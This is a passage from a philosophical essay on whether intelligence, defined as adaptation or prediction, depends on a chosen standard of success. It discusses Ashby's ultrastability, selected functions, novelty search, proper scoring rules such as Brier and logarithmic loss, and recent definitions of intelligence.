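The tester sets the weights, and A need not care about chess at all, so the weights are a standard of success, not A's goal. But they reflect what someone thinks is worth learning. Wang quotes with partial approval a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills "over a scope of tasks". Choosing that scope means choosing weights, because every task outside it gets a weight of zero.

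### Should the definition mention tasks?

Several researchers who replied to Wang wanted him to say more about what adaptation is for. The computer scientist Peter Stone made the mildest complaint. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), he observes that the phrase "adapt to its environment" does not by itself impose any requirements on beliefs, actions, tasks or problems. Readers need Wang's explanation as well as his definition, so Stone considers the definition less exact than a good one should be.

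In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue that task success should count for more, and they offer two kinds of counterexample. A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light and a record of their own movements, so they rarely lack a way to navigate. A Fragile Genius copes badly with uncertainty but does one impressive thing very well, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. They think most modern people are Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could find food or build a shelter without technology.

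Wang can handle the bee by saying that its navigation is mostly instinct, and that instinct may be excellent without being intelligent. The composer is a harder case for him. The composer adapts very poorly if the goal is to keep himself fed and in clean clothes, but he may learn faster than anyone alive if the goal is to write symphonies. Crosby and Shevlin call him intelligent because his goal is "particularly impressive or complex". But "impressive" describes the effect on an audience, and complexity alone isn't enough. A string of a million random digits is about as complex as a string of that length can be, yet copying it out takes very little intelligence. Their examples do show that people judge intelligence partly by what someone achieves, but adding "task success" to the definition leaves open which tasks count.

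Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, makes the critic's point most directly. He notes that Wang cannot mean adaptation in the sense that sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket, or in the sense of biological evolution. In Thórisson's view, evolution generates variety blindly and keeps whatever happens to survive, whereas a thinking agent uses goals to decide which results to accept. He therefore proposes to call intelligence "discretionarily constrained adaptation", meaning that the agent or someone else can freely add constraints on how the agent adapts, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or doing them before noon.

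Thórisson's amendment excludes the sand, because sand can't follow an instruction such as filling the bucket by noon. His reason for excluding evolution, that it cannot have arbitrary goals, is weaker. Natural selection takes no instructions, but breeders have turned wolves into lapdogs by choosing which animals reproduce, and programmers routinely evolve solutions to problems of their choosing by selecting which candidates reproduce. The constraints in these cases come from outside, but Thórisson allows external constraints. His other reason, that an intelligent agent can explain what it does and why, separates thought from evolution better, though it would also exclude most animals.

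Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, tries to state what researchers on general AI already agree on. For Xu, a system adapts if its performance, seen from outside, tends to improve "by certain metrics" while the environment is fairly stable, and its internal state changes in certain directions. He explains that these changes are not arbitrary because the system has goals. He also loosens Wang's condition that resources be insufficient, requiring only that they be limited. A neural network that learns by small corrections to its errors then counts as intelligent only while it is training.

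Xu's first condition builds the critic's premise into the definition. It requires a measure of performance but doesn't specify which one, so the same network could be improving by one metric and getting worse by another.

### Staying alive

A living thing seems to need no tester to choose its tasks, since it either stays alive or it doesn't. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952), a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, built a theory of adaptation on survival. He first rejected as "useless" the definition of adaptive behaviour as a correct response to a stimulus, because "correct" could only mean what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

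Ashby defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. Blood sugar is one such variable. It should stay between about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues starve, and about 0.18 per cent. If it drops below about 0.07 per cent, adrenaline makes the liver release sugar, and the animal gets hungry and eats. If it rises too far, insulin makes the liver take sugar up, the muscles and skin remove some, and the kidneys excrete the excess.

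Ashby applied the same test to learning. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it, stalk it, walk into it, or sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, moving back when the fire gets hotter and closer when it dies down. Only the cat's behaviour is adapted, because only the cat keeps its skin temperature within limits. Ashby went on to describe houses and cars, part by part, as devices that keep their owners' essential variables steady.

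The account also explains how a system could come to adapt without anyone having given it a purpose. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes Ashby's mechanism, ultrastability. While its essential variables stay within bounds, the organism goes on behaving as it does. When one of them leaves its bounds, this changes the parameters that govern the organism's behaviour, and they keep changing until the whole system settles into a new stable pattern. Di Paolo praises this as the only well-thought-out account of adaptation that isn't based on tasks. Ashby treats the organism as a "purposeless machine", so he has to explain purposeful behaviour rather than assume it.

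Di Paolo had tested the idea on simulated robots. He evolved robots to move toward light while keeping their neurons' activity within a certain range. If a neuron became too active or too quiet, its connections began to change. He then swapped each robot's left and right sensors. The robots became unstable, their connections changed, and eventually they moved toward the light again, although he had never evolved them to cope with swapped sensors.

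Here the standard of success differs from the mechanism's target. The neurons regulated only their own activity, while the experimenter judged the robots by whether they reached the light. Evolution had linked the two by selecting for both at once. If a robot's neural activity had settled while it drove away from the light, Ashby would have to call it stable, even though it had failed the experimenter's test.

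The word "essential" supplies the standard in Ashby's own definition. A stone is more stable than any animal. Ashby quotes the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who said that an ordinary stone, like an organism, exists only as long as its internal forces balance the external ones. Elsewhere Ashby claimed that all isolated systems governed by fixed laws move toward equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook entry, objects that this is an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely without settling. But if the claim were even roughly true, stability would be far too common to explain what is special about adapting. The cat by the fire differs from other stable things in which variables it keeps stable, and Ashby picks those out by their role in keeping it alive.

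Di Paolo finds the same gap. He asks in what sense a variable is essential if it can leave its limits without killing the animal. He attributes this problem to equating adaptation with bare survival.

Ashby raised a harder objection to his own theory when he asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at the fall of Syracuse was therefore the better adapted of the two. He found this not easy to answer, and replied that his theory was mainly about simpler creatures. This is a fair reply for a general theory of adaptation, but anyone who defines intelligence by survival needs a better one, since few people would call the soldier more intelligent than Archimedes.

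### Fitness and selected functions

Evolutionary biologists use a different standard, fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism of a given type can expect to have. Survival and fitness can conflict. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. Their essential variables end up far outside physiological limits, but salmon that did not make the trip would leave no descendants.

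Fitness can set the weights, but only relative to an environment and a time span. If the two learners live by finding their way through a forest, navigation matters and chess doesn't, so B is better adapted whatever a tester prefers. Now suppose one type of plant always leaves 2 offspring, while another leaves 4 in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad year. If good and bad years are equally common, the second type averages 2.25 offspring a year and looks fitter. But over one good year and one bad year, a plant of the first type leaves 2 × 2 = 4 descendants, and a plant of the second leaves 4 × 0.5 = 2. Biologists who want to predict which type will take over have a good reason to use the longer span. That reason comes from what they want to explain and doesn't require attributing a goal to the plants.

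The philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes two ways biologists attribute goals in evolution. Some treat an evolved organism as an agent with a goal, such as leaving many descendants. Others treat natural selection itself as the agent, as when they say that "Mother Nature" chooses the best design. Okasha thinks the first approach can be justified where an organism's traits work together toward a single end, but he is more doubtful about the second.

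Selection can favor some trees over others at every step without steering toward any outcome. Suppose a short tree leaves 10 seedlings in a forest of short trees and 4 in a forest of tall ones. A tall tree leaves 12 among short trees, because it gets more light, and 6 among tall trees, where all of them spend wood on trunks and shade one another. Tall trees leave more seedlings than short ones in both forests, so selection makes the forest tall, and the average falls from 10 seedlings per tree to 6. An agent that wanted fit trees would not have made the forest tall.

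Selection can still give functions to the parts of an organism. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in "Functions" (1973) that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump because that is why animals have them. Ruth Millikan developed a related theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), in which a trait's function depends on what it did for the organism's ancestors. A trait can therefore have a function that it usually fails to perform. Hardly any sperm cells fertilize an egg, but that is still their function, because the few that succeeded are why there are sperm today.

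A selected function is a standard of success that does not depend on anyone's wishes. A heart that pumps badly is a bad heart even if no one wants it to pump. So someone who defines intelligence as adaptation can accept that adaptation is toward something but deny that it is toward a goal.

Selected function, however, has two weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. First, it depends on history. If lightning struck a swamp and accidentally assembled an exact copy of a living physicist, the copy's organs would have no selected functions, as Millikan accepts. But the copy would solve equations as well as the original, so intelligence can hardly consist in performing selected functions. Second, people often use their intelligence in ways that leave them with fewer descendants. A couple who plan to have two children are no less intelligent than neighbours who can plan equally well but have eight.

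### What is good for the organism itself

Some researchers think that an organism has a standard of its own, which depends neither on an observer nor on its ancestors. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts, and it ceases to exist if this process stops. In "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005), Di Paolo argues that this makes some things good or bad from the cell's own point of view. Sugar is good for a bacterium because without food the processes that make it a bacterium would stop.

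Di Paolo saw that self-production alone gives only a crude norm, since an organism is either alive or dead, while organisms also do better or worse and can improve their situation. So he added a requirement, adaptivity, that the organism be able to tell, in some way, whether it is heading toward the limits of what it can survive, and act to turn back before it reaches them. A bacterium that swims toward more sugar while it still has some is doing this. "Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) builds on the idea by defining an agent as a self-sustaining system that regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

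A candle flame shows why the regulation matters. The flame helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it. But it does nothing to save itself as the wick runs down, and nobody thinks it has failed at anything when it goes out. The bacterium does act to save itself, which makes it much more natural to say that it has something to lose.

If the argument works, it gives the critic a goal that belongs to the system being judged, which the cases of the thermometer and the tide tables could not. Adaptation in Di Paolo's later sense is adaptation toward continuing to exist. But the argument applies only to living things and anything else that maintains itself in the same way. NARS would not qualify, because it has no processes of its own that stop if it reasons badly. The argument also does not show that survival is the only goal an organism can have. A hunger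 striker knows where the limits of survival are and approaches them on purpose, and she may plan her protest with great intelligence.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg thinks people should adapt toward more than survival or personal success. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) he complains that IQ scores rose by about thirty points over the twentieth century while people with high scores did little to stop climate change, pollution and other dangers to the species. He argues that intelligence should mean adaptation in a broad sense, which includes creative, analytical and practical skills and the wisdom to direct them toward a common good. On this view, people who use their talents to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense are not showing adaptive intelligence, however well they do it.

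Sternberg openly makes the common good part of his standard, but he could not have derived that from biology. Natural selection often favours individuals who do well at the expense of their neighbours, as it did the tall trees, so a preference for the common good has to come from ethics. Sternberg might answer that a species whose clever members destroy it has adapted badly in the plainest sense. That is true of the species, but it doesn't follow that each of the members was unintelligent. A swindler who invents a new kind of fraud has learned fast in an unfamiliar situation, and those who want to stop him would be unwise to think him stupid. Of all the definitions of intelligence as adaptation, Sternberg's most clearly contains a particular goal, so it would most restrict which final goals an intelligent system could have.

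### Dropping the target

Others have tried to define intelligence without any target. In "Open Ended Intelligence" (2017), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas object that the usual definitions begin with a finished agent facing a given problem or goal, and they ask where agents and problems come from. They argue that intelligence is the process of self-organization in which agents take shape, as when a child gradually comes to have a stable self, stable interests and a world that makes sense to her. On their view, this process also produces goals, so a definition of intelligence should not take them for granted.

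Weinbaum and Veitas have a point about origins. A newborn baby doesn't have the goal of winning at chess, and an account of intelligence that begins with that goal leaves out how she came to have it. But they also hold that more intelligence goes with more coordination among interacting parts. A critic can ask why more coordination should count as progress, since the atoms in a salt crystal are highly coordinated, and an army on parade is better coordinated than the same people arguing over how to end the war. Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that only some kinds of coordination count, such as those that make sense of the world, but the critic can then ask what counts as making better or worse sense of it. They could avoid the objection by declining to rank anything, but then they would be describing how intelligence develops without saying which of two systems has more of it.

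Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made a more testable attempt with an algorithm called novelty search, described in "Abandoning Objectives" (2011). An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly lets some of them reproduce with small random changes, normally those closest to the objective. Novelty search lets the most unusual candidates reproduce instead, without checking how close they are to the objective.

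Their best-known experiments used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, which had to reach a goal point before time ran out. The ordinary version of the algorithm favoured robots that ended up closer to the goal in a straight line. This misleads the search in a maze with dead ends, because a robot in a cul-de-sac right behind the goal scores better than one that has started on the long way round. The novelty version favoured robots that ended up in places few others had reached.

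In a maze of medium difficulty both versions succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary version about 56,000. In a harder maze, with more tempting dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The ordinary version, which rewarded progress toward the goal, succeeded in 3, no better than choosing the parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

This is a striking result, and it refutes the idea that a process can reach a difficult goal only by aiming at it. It does not show that one can do without a standard of success. The algorithm had to give every robot a novelty score, which was the average distance between its final position and those of its nearest neighbours among current and past robots:

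novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, n_k)]

Here n₁ to n_k are the k robots whose behaviour was most like that of robot x, and d is a measure of how different two behaviours are. Lehman and Stanley had to choose d, and they used distance on the floor of the maze. This suited the task because a population that keeps reaching new places in a closed maze must eventually reach the exit. If they had compared robots by how many times the left wheel turned, the algorithm would have bred robots with unusual wheel counts, with no particular reason for any of them to get out. When they opened the outer wall of the maze, so that a robot could find endless new places by driving into empty space, novelty search lost most of its advantage.

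Novelty is still an unusual standard. The first robot to reach the north-east corner gets a high score, but an identical robot that arrives there a hundred generations later gets a low one. No final state counts as success, and the robots don't try to be new, since each simply drives as its network determines. So adaptation need not be toward something, because a process can be directed away from what has already happened without having a destination. It still needs a measure of how far away it has got, and Lehman and Stanley, who knew where the exit was, chose distance across the floor.

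## Does the choice of loss function make prediction relative to a goal?

Comparing forecasters who give probabilities requires a loss function, which sets the penalty for each pair of probability and outcome, and two sensible loss functions can disagree about who did better. Prediction looks easier to score than adaptation because events settle whether a flat forecast, such as "it will rain", came true. Careful forecasters seldom make flat forecasts, though, and one who gives rain a 70 per cent chance is not simply wrong if the day stays dry.

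### Scoring a probability

The most obvious penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 0.7 then receives a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. This gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks the probability of rain is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says so, but only 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if she claims to be certain of rain.

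Levinstein (2017) gives an odder case in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 gets a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero gets a penalty of only 1, although she has in effect ruled out every possible result.

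Statisticians avoid this problem with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a loss function for probabilities, and it is proper if a forecaster can never lower her expected penalty by announcing a probability that she doesn't believe. It is strictly proper if announcing any other probability raises her expected penalty. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. If x is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, they are:

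Brier loss: (1 − x)² if the event happens, x² if it doesn't

Logarithmic loss: −ln x if the event happens, −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't

Under Brier loss, the forecaster who believes in a 0.7 chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports that belief and 0.3 if she claims rain is certain. Her expected penalty under logarithmic loss is also lowest when she reports her true belief. With logarithms to base 2, this loss equals the number of bits an ideal code would need to record the outcome, so it also measures compression.

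Both rules encourage forecasters to report the probabilities they believe, but the rules can rank two forecasters differently. Suppose that four events all happen. Forecaster A had given them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and forecaster B had given each 0.45.

| | Probabilities given | Total Brier loss | Total logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.64 |
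| Forecaster B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.21 | 3.19 |

A has a lower Brier loss than B but a higher logarithmic loss. Nearly all of A's penalty comes from the event that A thought almost impossible. Brier loss can't exceed 1 for a single event, while logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If A had given that event a probability of 0.001, A's Brier total would have risen by only 0.02 and its logarithmic total by 2.3.

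### Which mistakes matter

In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish found a way to describe how the two rules differ. His method covers every proper scoring rule, as well as comparisons of forecasters by how useful their forecasts are in any simple choice between two actions. Levinstein explains the connection with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The numbers show how good each result is for her.

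| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| No umbrella | −4 | 0 |

If x is the probability of rain, her expected payoff is −x − 2(1 − x) = x − 2 with the umbrella and −4x without it, so she should take it when x is greater than 2/5. Her decision depends only on whether her forecast is above or below 0.4, so forecasts of 0.41 and 0.99 serve her equally well. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day leaves her 2 worse off than leaving it at home, and getting caught in the rain without it leaves her 3 worse off than taking it. Dividing both by their sum gives losses of 2/5 and 3/5.

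Any choice between two actions that turns on a single event has a threshold like this. Call it q. After the same rescaling, acting when the event doesn't happen costs q, and failing to act when it does costs 1 − q. Alice may not know yet which decisions she will face, so she can give each threshold a weight m(q), which combines how likely she is to face it with how much would then be at stake. Her expected loss from relying on a forecast x is:

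if the event happens: ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, with q running from x to 1

if it doesn't: ∫ q m(q) dq, with q running from 0 to x

Each integral adds up the thresholds at which x would have led her to the wrong choice. Schervish's theorem, as Levinstein presents it, is that any such weighting produces a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if practically every threshold gets some weight. Every proper rule also comes from some weighting, apart from a few uninteresting exceptions. Giving all thresholds the same weight produces Brier loss. With m(q) = 2, the integral for an event that happens is (1 − x)². The weighting 1/(q(1 − q)) produces logarithmic loss, because the factor 1 − q cancels and the integral of 1/q from x to 1 is −ln x.

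For example, suppose the four events that A and B forecast were floods in four towns, and a relief agency had to decide beforehand whether to put up barriers in each. If barriers cost a tenth of the damage they prevent, the agency should put them up wherever the probability of a flood is above 0.1. It then protects all four towns if it uses B's forecasts, but leaves one to flood if it uses A's. If barriers cost six tenths of the damage, it protects three towns with A's forecasts and none with B's. B's forecasts are more useful at every probability threshold between 0.01 and 0.45, and A's are more useful at every threshold between 0.45 and 0.99.

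The Brier and logarithmic totals add up these results with different weights. Under Brier loss, A's disadvantage is 0.68 at the low thresholds and B's is 0.91 at the higher ones, so A has the lower total. Logarithmic loss gives a threshold of 0.01 about twenty-five times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. This raises A's disadvantage to 3.81 and B's to only 2.37, so B has the lower total.

Levinstein argues that people should use different scoring rules for different subjects. Someone estimating the chance that her house will burn down this year should care a good deal about the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001, since it affects what she should pay for insurance. Something close to logarithmic loss suits this case, but logarithmic loss itself isn't quite right, because the difference between one in a million and one in ten million won't affect anything she does. For rain, where most decisions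 depend on whether the probability is above or below about a half, Levinstein recommends something like the spherical score, a third proper rule that gives most weight to the middle thresholds.

The choice of loss function also affects which evidence is worth collecting. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her probability to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can take a one-in-five chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. Under Brier loss she should find out who is pitching, because her expected loss afterwards is 0.1875, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. Under logarithmic loss the gamble is slightly better, with an expected loss of about 0.55 compared with 0.56. So two inquirers with the same beliefs who care equally about accuracy could reasonably investigate different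 things.

This supports the critic, since the ranking of A and B does seem to depend on what someone wants to use the forecasts for. But a scoring rule reflects only how bad each kind of mistake is compared with the other, and people with opposite wishes about the world can agree about that. When Levinstein derives Alice's scoring rule from her table, he subtracts the loss she suffers from rain whatever she does, because it can't affect her decision. The rule therefore doesn't depend on whether she likes rain. Suppose a farmer faces the same choice as Alice but gains 10 whenever it rains. With the umbrella he gets 9 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, and without it he gets 6 and 0, so his threshold is still 2/5. Alice wants the day to stay dry and the farmer wants rain, yet each should judge a weather forecaster by the same rule.

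Schervish's theorem also doesn't show that anyone who chooses a rule has decisions in mind. A teacher who marks her pupils' forecasts with Brier loss because squares are easy to add up will rank them exactly as if she expected to face every decision threshold equally often at the same stakes. She is still committed to that ranking, but it would be strange to say that preparing for those decisions was her goal. It is safer to say that every proper rule favours forecasts that are useful for some mixture of decisions, whether or not anyone cares about that mixture.

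### What to predict, and how far ahead

Even if everyone agreed to use logarithmic loss, they would still have to decide what the forecasts should be about. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure of how predictable the interaction between an agent and its surroundings is. It involves three variables, which are what the agent observes (S), what it does (A) and what happens next (S′):

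P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is entropy, the average uncertainty of a variable in bits, and MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′. Once someone has fixed these three variables, the resulting value is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

But suppose that a place is equally likely to be always wet or always dry, and that no agent acts. Then H(S) = H(S′) = 1 bit, H(A) = 0 and P = 1/2. If the observer counts the result of a fair coin toss as part of what happens next, H(S′) rises to 2 bits while the mutual information stays at 1 bit, so P falls to 1/3 even though the weather is the same. The natural remedy is to leave out irrelevant variables like the coin, but which variables are irrelevant depends on what the observer wants to know.

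How far ahead to look can matter just as much. Suppose instead that each day's weather has a 90 per cent chance of being the same as the day before, and that half of all days are wet in the long run. One forecaster always gives a probability of 0.9 that the weather will be the same as today's, and another always says 0.5. For tomorrow, their expected Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.25. For a day a month from now, today's weather is almost no guide, and the expected losses are about 0.41 and 0.25. The first forecaster is therefore more useful to a holidaymaker the day before a trip, and the second is more useful when booking it a month ahead.

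Someone also has to decide how much each question counts. Levinstein observes that we are much more likely to have to act on whether it will rain than on whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand, so a practical score should give rain more weight. The usual way of training a language model applies the same logarithmic penalty to every token and adds up the results. This is also a weighting, because each kind of sentence counts in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. A chemist and a novelist could each reasonably want a different weighting.

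### Is accuracy a practical goal?

A defender of the prediction view can accept all this and still object to the word "goal". They can say that accuracy is an epistemic standard, one that concerns knowledge and belief, and that it applies whether or not accurate beliefs help anyone do anything. Some philosophers have built a theory on this idea. James Joyce, for example, argued in 1998 that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because, if they don't, some other set of degrees of belief would be closer to the truth whatever happened. He claimed that this argument used no practical considerations.

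*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) explains that the accuracy measures in this branch of philosophy are mathematically equivalent to the scoring rules people use to get honest forecasts and to loss functions in machine learning. The mathematics can't settle whether accuracy matters for its own sake, because the dispute is about why anyone should respect these measures.

Thomas Kelly made an influential argument that epistemic standards are independent of a person's goals in "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique" (2003). Kelly rejects the view that believing what the evidence supports is rational only as a means to an end, usually having true beliefs. If that view were right, he argued, people would have reason to follow the evidence only on subjects where they wanted the truth. But suppose you have no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was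 left-handed, and you come across strong evidence that he was. You then have good reason to believe it, although the belief serves none of your aims.

In another of his examples, somebody tells you the ending of a film you are looking forward to. You now have strong reason to believe that the film ends that way, even though your goal was to avoid having a true belief about the ending. More generally, two people with the same evidence have the same reasons to believe something even if they want different things, which is hard to explain if those reasons come from what they want.

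Defenders of the means-end view, which philosophers call epistemic instrumentalism, have several answers. One is that evidence determines what you should believe if you take up a question, and that you need an aim to take it up. This explains Russell's handedness fairly well but the film less well, because there you would have preferred never to consider the question, yet you still have reason to believe the answer. Another is that the aim belongs to a community. A society that shares information benefits when its members follow the evidence even on subjects that don't interest them, since someone else may need to know.

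Steglich-Petersen and Skipper offer a different kind of support in a paper in *Mind*. They ask how epistemic and practical reasons for a belief could combine into one overall reason. Suppose a patient will recover faster if she overestimates her chances. The evidence is a reason against the optimistic belief, and her health is a reason for it. If the two reasons have nothing in common, it is hard to see how to weigh them against each other. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper argue that if epistemic reasons are a kind of means-end reason, this becomes the more familiar problem of weighing different means-end reasons. That is an advantage of the view, though Kelly could reply that some reasons may not be comparable.

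Kelly's examples seem convincing about single beliefs. If he is right, a forecaster can meet or fail an epistemic standard without having accuracy as a goal, which is another reason not to equate a standard of success with the system's own goal. Instrumentalism doesn't weaken this conclusion much, especially if the relevant aim can belong to a community.

But a definition of intelligence has to determine which of two imperfect predictors is better, as well as what it would be best to believe, and Kelly's argument doesn't help with that comparison. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.1 for some event, and one person says 0.01 and another says 0.25. The person who says 0.01 does better under Brier loss, with an expected loss 0.008 higher than that of someone who says 0.1, compared with 0.023 higher for the person who says 0.25. Under logarithmic loss, the person who says 0.25 does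 better, with an expected loss 0.072 higher, compared with 0.144 higher for the other. Both are wrong by the epistemic standard, but that standard doesn't determine which of them is more wrong.

Levinstein makes a similar point against philosophers who want accuracy to be purely epistemic. He doubts that any intuitive idea of accuracy could make one measure correct for everyone. He reports that some of these philosophers think the choice of rule depends on each person's epistemic values, while others think one rule is correct, usually the Brier score. But he allows that there may be a good non-practical argument for proper rules that nobody has found yet.

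Some reasons for preferring one rule don't involve decisions. Suppose three horses run a race. One forecaster gives the eventual winner 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, while another gives the winner 0.5, one loser 0.5 and the other 0. Their squared errors add up to 0.375 and 0.5, so the second forecaster does worse because of how he divided the probability between the losing horses. Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability each gave to the winner, so it rates them equally. For events with three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only smooth proper rule with this property. Someone who thinks we should judge forecasters only by the probability they gave to what happened therefore has an argument for logarithmic loss.

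The statistician Robert Winkler gave another reason for favouring the logarithmic rule. A payoff that depends on the forecast and the outcome can be used to keep a forecaster honest or to evaluate her, and he showed that only a logarithmic payoff can do both. But with only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every rule depends only on the probability given to what happened, and the first argument can't by itself decide between A and B. Winkler's argument, in turn, appeals to what people want a score to do. In a review of scoring rules, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) recommend strictly proper ones partly because researchers can tailor them to the scientific problem at hand. That would be an odd recommendation if there were one correct measure of accuracy.

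Accuracy is therefore an epistemic standard, but an incomplete one, because it does not determine which questions to answer. Someone who is simply curious about the stars might choose the questions as legitimately as a sailor who needs the stars to navigate. But that choice still depends on the person's interest in one subject rather than another, which a standard of accuracy does not supply.

### Definitions that add benefit to prediction

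Of the recent attempts to define or measure intelligence by prediction, David Gamez's tries to do the most with accuracy alone. In *Measuring intelligence in natural and artificial systems*, he complained that the dependence of earlier universal measures on goals and rewards "creates serious problems". Gamez (2025) therefore proposes to add up the accuracy of an agent's predictions while it interacts with its normal environment, and to correct the total for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. The correction uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which Legg and Hutter also used to set their weights. He reports that the method could measure the intelligence of an agent in a virtual maze and of another that predicted time series.

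Gamez hopes eventually to place humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that one system could have twice as much intelligence as another. The scale would avoid rewards, but it would depend heavily on what counts as a system's "normal environment". A bat's normal environment contains moths to intercept in the dark, and an accountant's contains tax returns. If each makes predictions only about its own environment, that environment determines which predictions count and how often. This is a principled way to choose the weights, because nobody picks them to favour a particular system. But an animal's environment partly reflects its needs, since bats go where the moths are, and an AI system's developers or users decide what its normal environment is.

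Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition that would allow fair comparisons between humans and AI systems. He judges six definitions, including adaptation to an environment, reward maximization and predictive ability, by the same four requirements from Carnap that Wang used. He thinks the predictive definition explains a lot and is practical to test, but doesn't adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefits. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with gainability, the ability to benefit from those predictions.

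Chen's addition addresses a real difficulty, since someone who foresaw every fire in her street but never thought of leaving a burning house would be a strange model of intelligence. But benefit depends on more than intelligence. In the Greek myth, Cassandra foresees the fall of Troy and gains nothing, because Apollo has made sure nobody believes her. It would be unfair to call her less intelligent for that. Chen could reply that she still has the ability and lacks only the opportunity, but he would then need a way to separate the two, much as McCarthy had to separate the computational part of achieving goals from wealth and strength.

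A bigger problem is what counts as a benefit. Chen himself requires the words in a definition to be equally precise for humans and AI systems, and he says "memory" may fail this test because it means different things in the two cases. "Benefit" is at least as risky. We know roughly what it means for a person to benefit from a weather forecast, but a program that buys and sells shares all day has no obvious benefit except the one its owner receives. If we count the owner's profit, we are judging the program by somebody else's goal, and if we give the program a goal so that it can benefit, the definition is close to McCarthy's.

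Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, limit their proposal to biological intelligence. They describe it as a form of accurate prediction that produces adaptive control, though they say that prediction "is not everything". On their account, an organism has limited information about a changing environment and tries to reduce its uncertainty. They judge a prediction's success by its accuracy, but they also think an organism should be able to carry predictions over from one situation to another, so that it can prepare for action and use its energy well.

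Their account of adaptation supplies the missing standard. An organism is well adapted if it is likely to survive and reproduce in its environment, and an artificial system if it is likely to persist and to replicate or spread information. Accuracy therefore matters because it helps a system survive. This gives a reason to weight some predictions more heavily than others, but it also brings in the problems with using survival and fitness to measure intelligence. Extending the account to machines is also doubtful, because a computer virus persists and spreads information very well without being especially intelligent.

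Poth and colleagues draw on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly tries to reduce the difference between what it expects to sense and what it does sense. It can do this by changing its expectations or by acting to make them come true. Because action can make a prediction true, their kind of accuracy differs from a weather forecaster's. A man who predicts every morning that he will eat lunch at noon, and then does, makes excellent forecasts because he controls the outcome. Another man who predicts that he will skip lunch, and does, scores equally well, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether either man's plan was sensible. Levinstein excludes such cases when he uses Schervish's theorem, because he assumes that neither a person's beliefs nor her actions affect the event she is forecasting.

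Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, deny that prediction is enough for intelligence. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They accept that a language model can predict human language extremely well from statistical patterns alone, but they think it lacks any ordering of its symbols as good or bad. On their account, motivation requires a difference between the present state and a preferred one, and correlations between symbols don't provide this.

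They seem to be right that accurate prediction involves no such ordering. A loss function ranks forecasts, not outcomes. Under the usual proper scoring rules, a forecaster who was certain of rain on a wet day and one who was certain of sunshine on a fine day both incur zero loss, so the rules don't rank either kind of day above the other. Similarly, when a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 as the next word, that number is an estimate of how likely the word is, not how desirable it is.

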